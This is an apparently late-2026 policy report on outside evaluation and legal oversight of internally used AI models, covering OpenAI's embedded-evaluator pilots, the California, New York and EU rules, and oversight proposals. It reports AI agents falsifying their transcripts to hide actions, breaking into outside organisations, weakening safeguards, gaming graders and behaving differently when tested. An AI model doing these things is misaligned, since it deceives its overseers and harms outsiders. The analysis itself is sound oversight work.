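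The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the organisation under assessment. The dismissed researchers also addressed their letter to the committee, so it may have to judge both how OpenAI treats its evaluators and how OpenAI treated the employees who worked with them. Direct access to the committee is still very useful to an evaluator, who would otherwise depend on staff like those who let the hacking test continue in June. However, an appeal that took three weeks would use up half of a six-week pilot.

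If an appeal fails, Transluce's remedy is to tell the public. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should have. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot.

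These rights are a clear improvement on METR's spring pilot, which allowed unmarked redactions and unannounced withdrawal. Readers of the new reports should at least learn where some of the gaps are, although if OpenAI refuses a request for training records, for example, they still won't know what the records contain.

Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because people in this field move between evaluators and companies (Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI). But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-qualified critic, and Transluce doesn't describe any requirement for OpenAI to give reasons for a rejection.

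### Did OpenAI retreat from the pledge?

Many AI safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

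The objection about Slack matters because internal messages contain information that formal records don't. A monitoring log from June would show the alert about the hacking test, for example, but the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue might appear only in their messages to each other.

Korbak objected to the whole design. In his view, embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz was more pleased with the agreements, because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily and chosen credible partners. But he agreed that they did not meet Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the promise. The accord requires much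 less, so OpenAI may well have met it.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and to share what it learns so the industry can develop good practice. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

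The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start small. Nobody has much experience with letting outsiders work inside an AI company, and a mistake could expose a model's weights or a customer's data. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between Altman's promise and the agreements, because there was no standard when he made the promise either. By November OpenAI also had some examples to follow, including Apollo's published principles and the terms Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

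A narrow scope has advantages too. Six people can't examine a whole company in four months, and an evaluator who agrees in advance on a few specific claims to test is more likely to finish with a definite answer. But Korbak argues that an evaluator with a fixed assignment finds mainly what somebody already thought to look for. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, because the investigators learned of the falsified transcripts only on a visit that OpenAI had not originally planned.

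Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI had kept the pledge by the end of November 2026. OpenAI may still keep it. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### Apollo's complaint in December

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already stated that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It had gone ahead anyway, but now thought OpenAI was interpreting those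 terms even more narrowly. Faisal reported on 5 December, in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

OpenAI seems to promise more in its November announcement than Meinke described. For the first stage alone, it listed selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. However, the word "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion. OpenAI and Meinke may also be describing different parts of the assessment, which has two stages. OpenAI could have meant its restriction to apply only to the first.

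If Meinke is right about the full scope, Apollo can't do most of what it set out to do. It wanted to find out whether models had tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, which evidence from training can't settle. Its conclusions about training would also cover only one part of one model, whereas the habits OpenAI found in the Hugging Face prototype developed over several training runs. Researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

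Apollo also planned to assess whether people could detect the reasoning behind a subversion attempt. This became more urgent in October, when Korbak and colleagues warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Before his dismissal, Korbak was investigating why this had happened in Astra-class models. An evaluator who sees only one model can't tell whether monitoring is getting harder from one model to the next.

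Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly has already helped it, because outsiders learned about the disagreement while OpenAI still had more than three months of the pilot left to widen the access. If OpenAI doesn't widen it, Apollo's reports can list the questions it couldn't assess.

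## What laws require for models used only inside a company

METR, Apollo and Transluce got access to unreleased models because the companies agreed to it. A company that gives outsiders no access still has legal duties in some places, but nearly all of them require it only to write about its models. Of the rules below, only the EU's let an outsider insist on testing a model, and lawyers dispute whether those rules apply to a model that never goes on sale.

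Suppose a company in San Francisco, with a research office in New York, uses a new model from 1 January to 30 June 2027. Agents running on the model write code, start training runs and help design the company's next model. The company then retires the new model without offering it to customers, though it sells other models in America and Europe. The company earns more than $500 million a year and trained the new model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the state laws on the largest developers apply.

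| Rule | What the company owes for this model | To whom | When | Does an outsider test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that covers internal use | The public | Reviewed yearly | No |
| | Summaries of its internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | No |
| | Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | No |
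| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a statement identifying the company | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours; statement renewed every two years | No |
| EU AI Act | Disputed; if the Act applies, risk assessment, a safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Throughout the model's life | Possibly, if the Commission orders it |
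| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, because access is voluntary | The federal government | Up to 30 days before a release | No |

### California: a confidential summary every three months

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as "to make a frontier model available to a third party". The company in the example never does this, so it never has to publish the transparency report that California requires with each new model. That report would have summarised the company's risk assessments and disclosed how far outside evaluators took part. (Lending the model to an evaluator wouldn't trigger the report either, because the law's definition of deployment leaves out evaluation.)

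The company has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including risks "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess these risks, but the law lets the company decide what to commit to. A framework could apparently provide for outside tests only before a public release, in which case the company would not have to arrange one for the model in the example. But if the framework promised an outside test before extensive internal use, skipping that test would break the law.

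Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ...". The office coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. In the example, the company would send about two summaries, one around the end of March and one around the end of June. It can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing.

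The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. This definition leaves out most of what METR studied at Anthropic. A company could truthfully report that its model was very unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, and not mention that the model had doubled the pace of the company's research.

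The public doesn't see the summaries. The office must restrict access to "personnel with a specific need to know the information", and California's public records law does not apply to them. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

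### Incidents and whistleblowers in California

The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of the model's weights and loss of control of the model count only if they result in death or injury. The third kind of incident is harm from a catastrophe that has already happened.

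The fourth kind is the most relevant to internal use. It covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" meant to contain it. If agents in the example falsified their logs in April to hide their actions, the company would have to report this only when the behaviour also showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it did. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and by all accounts cost far less than $1 billion, would probably count only under this fourth kind, if at all.

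SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report concerns about catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act on them. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

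These whistleblower provisions don't protect reports to outside evaluators. They would protect a safety researcher who thought in April that the model was deceiving its monitors and told the attorney general, but not one who told METR. They also don't cover an engineer who only uses the model, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services test the model or demand the assessments behind the summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that regulators have to take the company's description at face value. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

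### New York: registration and a shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the first day of the example. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also added the quarterly summaries on internal use, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

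As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If a researcher in a company's New York office runs agents on a model, the model is arguably operating there in part, even if the servers are in Texas. If the company kept the model away from its New York staff and computers, the law probably wouldn't apply.

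New York is stricter than California in several ways. A company must send summaries quarterly unless the regulator, a new office in the department that supervises banks and insurers, agrees to another schedule. The company must report an incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so it can't wait for a long investigation to finish. Fines reach $3 million for repeated violations. The regulator may also share the summaries with other government bodies.

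A large developer must also file a disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people to contact, but it doesn't have to list any models. In January, the regulator would therefore know about the company but not necessarily about the model.

New York's law offers whistleblowers less than California's does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. It also dropped a third-party audit requirement, which California doesn't have either. The new office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask for more than summaries without new legislation.

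### Europe: whether using a model puts it on the market

The EU AI Act regulates AI models largely as products. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, have duties under the Act for models they place on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must also address what the Act calls systemic risks, which include loss of control. The company in the example sells nothing based on this model, so these duties may seem not to apply.

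Kwon and Casper think that internal use can often count as placing a model on the market. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". A company makes a model part of such a system by connecting it to tools, code and servers, which it must do before the model can do research. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the model in the example is placed on the market in January, when the agents start work.

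The argument is open to challenge because Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The company could argue that its research fits this description. A regulator could answer that the research produces the next product, and that under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them the way the Act's articles do.

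Where the model is used may matter even more. Kwon and Casper's reading concerns systems that a company uses in the EU. If only staff in San Francisco and New York use the model, on American servers, the company does not seem to have put anything into service in the EU. That would change if a team in Paris were given access.

### The research exemption

Even if the model is in use in Europe, the company can invoke the Act's exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper take this to cover models built for science, such as one that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. They argue that using a model to speed up commercial development is product research, which doesn't qualify.

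Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model reaches the market or enters service. This more clearly covers experiments to find out what a new model can do than the use of agents running on that model to write code for the next one, because those agents are doing the work of employees. But both often happen in the same week, and the company may keep training the model on the results of the agents' work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which helps a company that never sells the model.

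No court has yet decided when EU law applies to a model used only inside a company. In the example, the company could reasonably argue that it has no obligations under EU law, and the Commission could reasonably disagree.

### What the Code of Practice would add

If the Act applies, the company can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most directly addresses how to assess a model. Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They may have to reassess a model if it gets new tools or more computing power for producing answers. They must also report serious incidents, even those involving a model they never release. However, signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable.

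The Code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. It makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked early for a suitable evaluator but found none. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, so it is unclear when an outside test would be due for a model with no launch date.

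Kwon and Casper say that for an internal-only model, the Commission would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures, because the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when a company places the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company should have to submit the detailed report too. No real case has tested either reading.

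### What the Commission can do, and what it has asked

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how a developer must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the Act covers the model in the example, those experts could test it without the developer's invitation.

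Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million, far more than a penalty under either state law. Only 40 of the 140 staff in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The Commission first used those powers in late August, when it demanded information on security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

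OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into outside organisations. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

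As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that it could do so in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic".

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such incidents because they happened during testing, which falls under the research exemption. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both positions are easier to judge if the models used in the Hugging Face attack are considered separately. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the attacking agents, so it presumably had a continuing duty to assess that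 model's risks, including the risk of running it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype that ran the other agents.

OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to the headline of another Euractiv report. This suggests that the company thought the Act might cover at least part of the incident, although it may have notified the EU as a precaution or because of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Commission won a case about GPT-5.6 Sol alone, that would not settle the status of the model in the example.

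### Washington and London

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the US executive order of June 2026 as a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release, so the 30-day period never begins. The company could still offer the model to the government, but the order gives it no reason to.

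The government has also pressured companies in ways that fall outside the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. But the threat of a delayed release gives the government little leverage over a company that doesn't plan to release its model.

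It is hard to tell what CAISI, the US testing institute, has been able to examine. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't check whether companies have used it to share any model they did not intend to sell.

More information is public about the UK's AISI, but it covers models close to release, such as the Claude models that AISI tested for about a week or less. No public record shows that AISI saw OpenAI's prototype. Companies have been willing to show governments a model that isn't on general sale, but this access depends on the company choosing to offer it. For example, Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos.

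### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that let internal models escape oversight. One is scope ambiguity, where a law doesn't make clear whether it covers internal use. Their main American example is the word "extensively", which neither California nor New York defines. If five researchers try a model in January and 500 depend on it by March, neither law specifies when its use became extensive.

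The word "extensively" matters less in the example than they suggest, because it appears only in the requirement that the framework describe how the company reviews its safeguards. The duty to send summaries applies to any amount of internal use. A bigger loophole may be that the company must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes. If it assesses the model in January and never again, it arguably has little to add in June. In Europe, however, the scope is unclear, and the company could go the whole six months without knowing whether the Act applied.

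### Assessments that go out of date

Laws written for products usually expect a company to assess a finished version before selling it, but internal models can change every week. The company in the example might assess its model in January, train it on the company's own code in February, and let it start experiments without approval in March. Kwon and Casper point out that each change can look minor to the company, and that under the American laws the company decides which changes are large enough to require new disclosures.

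Quarterly summaries are the most frequent reports in any of the rules compared, but even these can miss a lot. A summary from OpenAI at the end of March 2026 would have come too early to mention the message board that the agents began using in May. One at the end of June would have come three days after an alert whose importance OpenAI did not yet understand. More frequent reports would have helped only if OpenAI had known what to include.

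The European approach of reassessing a model after a material change suits internal use better than reassessing it on a fixed schedule. But the developer still decides which changes are material, and if it misjudges a change to an unreleased model, nobody outside the company is likely to notice.

### Information that only the company has

A regulator can learn about a model on sale without the company's help, through customer complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage. None of these exist for an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to establish that a law covers a model, but has no power to demand that information until it has done so. For example, California would have to rely on the company to disclose that it had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 does direct a state department, when recommending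 changes to the law's definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

This gap is the most serious of the three in the example, because even with better definitions and more frequent reports, the regulator would still rely on the company's own account. METR caught the understatement in Anthropic's public risk report because it had also read the private version. An official who received only a summary would have had nothing to compare it with. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, the signatories similarly complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

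### The case for light rules

One reason to regulate internal models less than public ones is that research would suffer if every experimental model needed approval before anyone could use it. A safety team may train a deceptive model to see whether a monitor catches it, then train a slightly different one the next day. Kwon and Casper accept that badly drafted rules could discourage such useful experiments. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that, despite its research exemptions, the AI Act in many cases fails to account for how AI researchers work. New York avoids part of the problem by exempting academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

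This is a good argument for exempting short experiments, but it is much weaker for the model in the example. After six months of daily use, with permission to change code and start training runs, that model is part of how the company operates. The Hugging Face case also shows that an internal test can harm outsiders.

The present rules require little work from companies that earn over $500 million a year, since a summary every three months might take a few employees a few days. Delays could hurt them far more. If the company had to wait the 20 business days the European Code suggests for an outside test, it would lose four of its 26 weeks with the model, while a competitor under lighter rules kept working. It could avoid most of that loss by letting staff use the model under tighter restrictions during the test. Regulators would also need enough experts to understand what they received, and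 the AI Office's 40 safety staff already have to monitor every large developer in the European market.

The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. California's legislature justified keeping the filings secret by finding that disclosing them could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". A useful account of an internal model might include which tasks its monitors miss, or where the company keeps the weights. A thief could steal it from any office that holds a copy, and New York's regulator can forward its copies to other agencies. The summaries that companies must file now probably contain too little detail to help a thief much. Fuller filings, with test results and examples of how the model got past its monitors, would let a regulator check the company's claims but would also help a thief far more.

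## Proposals for outside oversight of internal use

Neither California nor New York lets an outsider test a model that a company uses only internally, and lawyers dispute whether European rules allow it. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems in general get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

Three proposals deal specifically with internal use. In its April 2025 primer, Apollo Research asks companies to control who uses a new model and to tell the government about it. In October 2026, METR proposed that companies let it assess them and report to the public. Under Apollo's principles from autumn 2026, evaluators would work inside a company to test specific claims about its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical detail, such as how often evaluators should report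 and who should hear about a problem that the company ignores. Most of the team works at GovAI, an AI policy research institute.

| | Stix and colleagues | METR | Apollo Research, 2026 | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight? | A plan to start using a model internally | A regular schedule | Nothing in particular; evaluators stay throughout development | Nothing in particular, though serious incidents prompt extra investigations |
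| Who looks? | The company's own team and board; government agencies | METR | Outside evaluators | Outside evaluators, from several organisations if necessary |
| What may they see? | Test results and safety documents | Evidence on incidents, safeguards and the speed of research | Evidence from training, tests and internal use | What the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see |
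| What may they publish? | The primer asks for no public report | A public report that discloses redactions | Public reports | A detailed public report at least every three months |
| Who can stop or restrict internal use? | The company, through its new board | The company | The company | The company, whose board hears serious concerns |

All four proposals would give outsiders more information, and some would give them a way to reach the board, but none would let them order a company to stop using a model.

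### Apollo's 2025 primer: rules before staff start using a model

Stix and colleagues want companies' safety policies to explicitly cover decisions to start using a model internally. For example, before a company gave 500 engineers a new model that can write most of its research code, it would test the model for scheming and put suitable controls in place.

The primer also suggests rules on who may use the model and for what, with tiers of access based on need and perhaps security clearances. An accountant might get access to the model for spreadsheets, while only a small group could let it work as an agent on the company's training code.

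Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules, using technical monitoring and human reviewers. A company could invite outsiders onto the board. But the primer makes its recommendations to companies rather than legislators, so the company would choose those outsiders and could presumably replace them.

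Government is the main outside party in this scheme. The company would write a system card before using a model internally, as well as before launching it, and share the card with relevant agencies and cleared staff. It would also plan with governments for emergencies that its other measures fail to prevent. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could receive benefits in return, such as access to energy or help with security.

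The primer covers risks from obedient models as well as misbehaving ones, which is one reason to inform the government. A company with an obedient model could gain a great deal of economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. An evaluator looking for scheming would find nothing wrong with that model, but an official who knew what it could do might see the problem.

Stix and colleagues took these ideas partly from the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. Those rules include risk evaluations, limits on who may handle the material, and duties to share safety information with selected people. They are useful precedents because they apply to work inside a laboratory, before there is a product. The comparison is weaker on timing because a model, unlike a chemical, may be changed by new training the week after its assessment.

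The primer's main weakness as outside oversight is that the company would do most of the overseeing. The agencies would receive documents that the company wrote, much as California's emergency office does now, but these documents would be more detailed and would arrive before internal use begins.

Someone would also need to check that the Deployment Team did its job, and the company's internal audit team could do part of this. Internal auditors are company employees, but they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. They could, for example, pick 50 alerts from the past month and find out whether anybody had read them. They already have permission to see confidential material, so they can start without the long negotiations that outside evaluators need. But their reports normally stay inside the company, and they depend on it for their salaries.

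Internal audit therefore works best alongside outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them, because internal teams know their own systems deeply while outsiders bring independence, specialised skills and a fresh view.

### METR's October 2026 proposal: evidence for the public

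METR's proposal, aimed at readers outside the company, identifies the questions about internal AI development on which METR thinks the public needs more evidence. The questions cover alignment, safeguards and AI R&D acceleration. The proposal also explains how companies could work with METR to produce that evidence.

On alignment, METR would analyse the incidents a company has recorded and examine whether training may have hidden signs of something worse. A fall in the number of incidents can be misleading. If a company finds its agents faking test results and trains the next model until it sees no more faking, the new model may have become honest, or it may have learned which kinds of faking people notice. An assessor who has only the new model's incident list can't tell which happened, and also needs to know what the company did about the old incidents.

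On safeguards, METR would analyse whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm.

METR would also estimate how much automation is speeding up the growth of models' abilities, as it did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Faster progress shortens the time that the other findings stay useful, even though it isn't a harm in itself. For example, if METR finds in March that agents are too clumsy to survive an investigation, that finding will be reassuring for less time if the company's models are improving twice as fast as before.

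METR wants readers to know how much it was able to see. Under the transparency approach used in its November reports, METR can disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It also describes the scope of its work. In their October review, for instance, Jurkovic and colleagues start by explaining that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and that the review was "relatively lightweight". Readers can then tell that agreement with the report isn't an independent check of its facts.

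A report of this kind doesn't certify that a company is safe. Cotra argued in September that there may be no sound basis for such a certificate yet, because research on the risk of losing control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models better behaved or only better at the benchmarks, so an evaluator couldn't justify giving a company a pass on that evidence.

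Access alone doesn't guarantee evidence that can be published. An evaluator may see every internal document and still lack a good test to run. It may also find good evidence that the company won't let it publish, as happened to METR at Anthropic. METR's disclosure rules help with the second problem only by letting readers know that the evidence exists.

Access has produced results when evaluators had a narrow question and a way to answer it. In the autumn, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. METR's similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found new weaknesses. A company can fix such weaknesses even if they are never made public.

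METR would have no power to make the company fix anything. Its influence would depend on what others did after reading the report. A legislator might hold a hearing, or a large customer might ask for better safeguards before renewing a contract. This kind of pressure takes time, and it works less well for a model the company doesn't sell, since no customer can refuse to buy it.

### Apollo's 2026 principles: four claims to test

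In its principles, Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims about its own models, and then report publicly. To be checkable, a claim must be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "no agent tried to switch off its monitor this year" rather than "we take scheming seriously".

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. This would include an agent altering the next model's training data to make that model harder to control, but not an agent making an honest mistake in the same data.

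Apollo's claims appear in the left column below. The other two columns give examples of evidence that would bear on each.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A search of training records finds no rewarded attempts, and later checkpoints are no more inclined to subvert than earlier ones | The company rewarded attempts, or the tendency grew during training |
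| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | Skilled testers give it many realistic opportunities and it takes none | It repeatedly takes such an opportunity |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Nearly complete logs, searched by methods known to work, contain no attempt | One genuine attempt |
| People would detect subversive reasoning | Monitors catch known examples, and the model's reasoning stays readable | Monitors miss known examples, or a model acts on plans that its written reasoning doesn't show |

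The claim about training is the hardest to check from outside, because the evidence is a record of what happened over weeks or months. In an earlier proposal for "training-run assessments", Apollo Research listed what an outsider could examine, including checkpoints from different stages, the model's attempts at training tasks, the tasks themselves, the signals that determined its rewards, and the company's responses to warning signs.

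After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found cases in its records where training had rewarded agents for breaking rules. An outsider who had found the same records in June could have told OpenAI that training was encouraging agents to get around restrictions. Such evidence can refute a claim, but a search that finds nothing is less conclusive, because it may have used the wrong search terms or missed a whole set of tasks.

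Comparing checkpoints can show how a model's behaviour changes during training. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for, or over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Testing only the last checkpoint might have revealed this preference, but not that training was strengthening it.

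Tests of the model's tendencies have a different weakness. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave more safely than they otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in an evaluation and act differently in real use. It argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Passing a test is still some evidence that a model will behave safely, especially if the test resembles ordinary work, but that evidence weakens as models get better at spotting tests.

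Apollo's version of the claim about internal use contains the word "never", so a single case would refute it. OpenAI probably could not have made this claim in the autumn of 2026, because two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards, which seems to fit Apollo's definition of subversion. That doesn't mean OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A company in this position might more usefully claim that attempts at subversion are rare, that it catches them quickly and that they achieve nothing, though it would need separate evidence for each.

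A company that finds no attempts also has to show that it would have noticed them. If its monitors miss half of the known examples in a test, finding no attempts in its logs is weak evidence that there were none. Readable reasoning also matters because it makes attempts easier to detect. And since agents in the July attack falsified some of their own transcripts, a complete transcript isn't necessarily reliable.

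Cotra pointed out that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or refute, and her criticism applies to this plan too. Apollo could reply that its principles are a way to get companies to make such claims. That seems worth trying even if the first answers are disappointing, because a developer that can't support one of the four claims would at least have to say so, and evaluators at different companies could compare the reasons.

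Apollo is less clear about what should happen when a claim fails. It presents the claims as conditions for continuing safely, which implies that a company should pause or change course if it can't make them. But the company would decide whether the evidence was bad enough to require that.

### What evaluators need to do the work

All of these plans depend on how much evaluators can see. One scheme for external evaluations divides access into three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they get a partial view of how the model works and substantial information about it. At the highest level, they can examine the model's inner workings directly and get comprehensive information, such as details of its training data and the company's own test results.

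Those levels make evaluations easier to compare, but they describe access to a particular model, and internal oversight also requires access to the company. An evaluator with the highest level of access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 could have studied every number inside it and still not known that OpenAI's prototype existed. The length of access also matters, since three days with full access may be less useful than three weeks with partial access.

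The AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the relationship between evaluators and companies, six days after Amodei's and Altman's pledges. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks companies to give evaluators the access a highly privileged employee would have for the same work, with exceptions for customers' data. It also asks that evaluators be able to talk candidly and one to one with relevant staff. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo falls short of that because it has a list of pre-approved employees.

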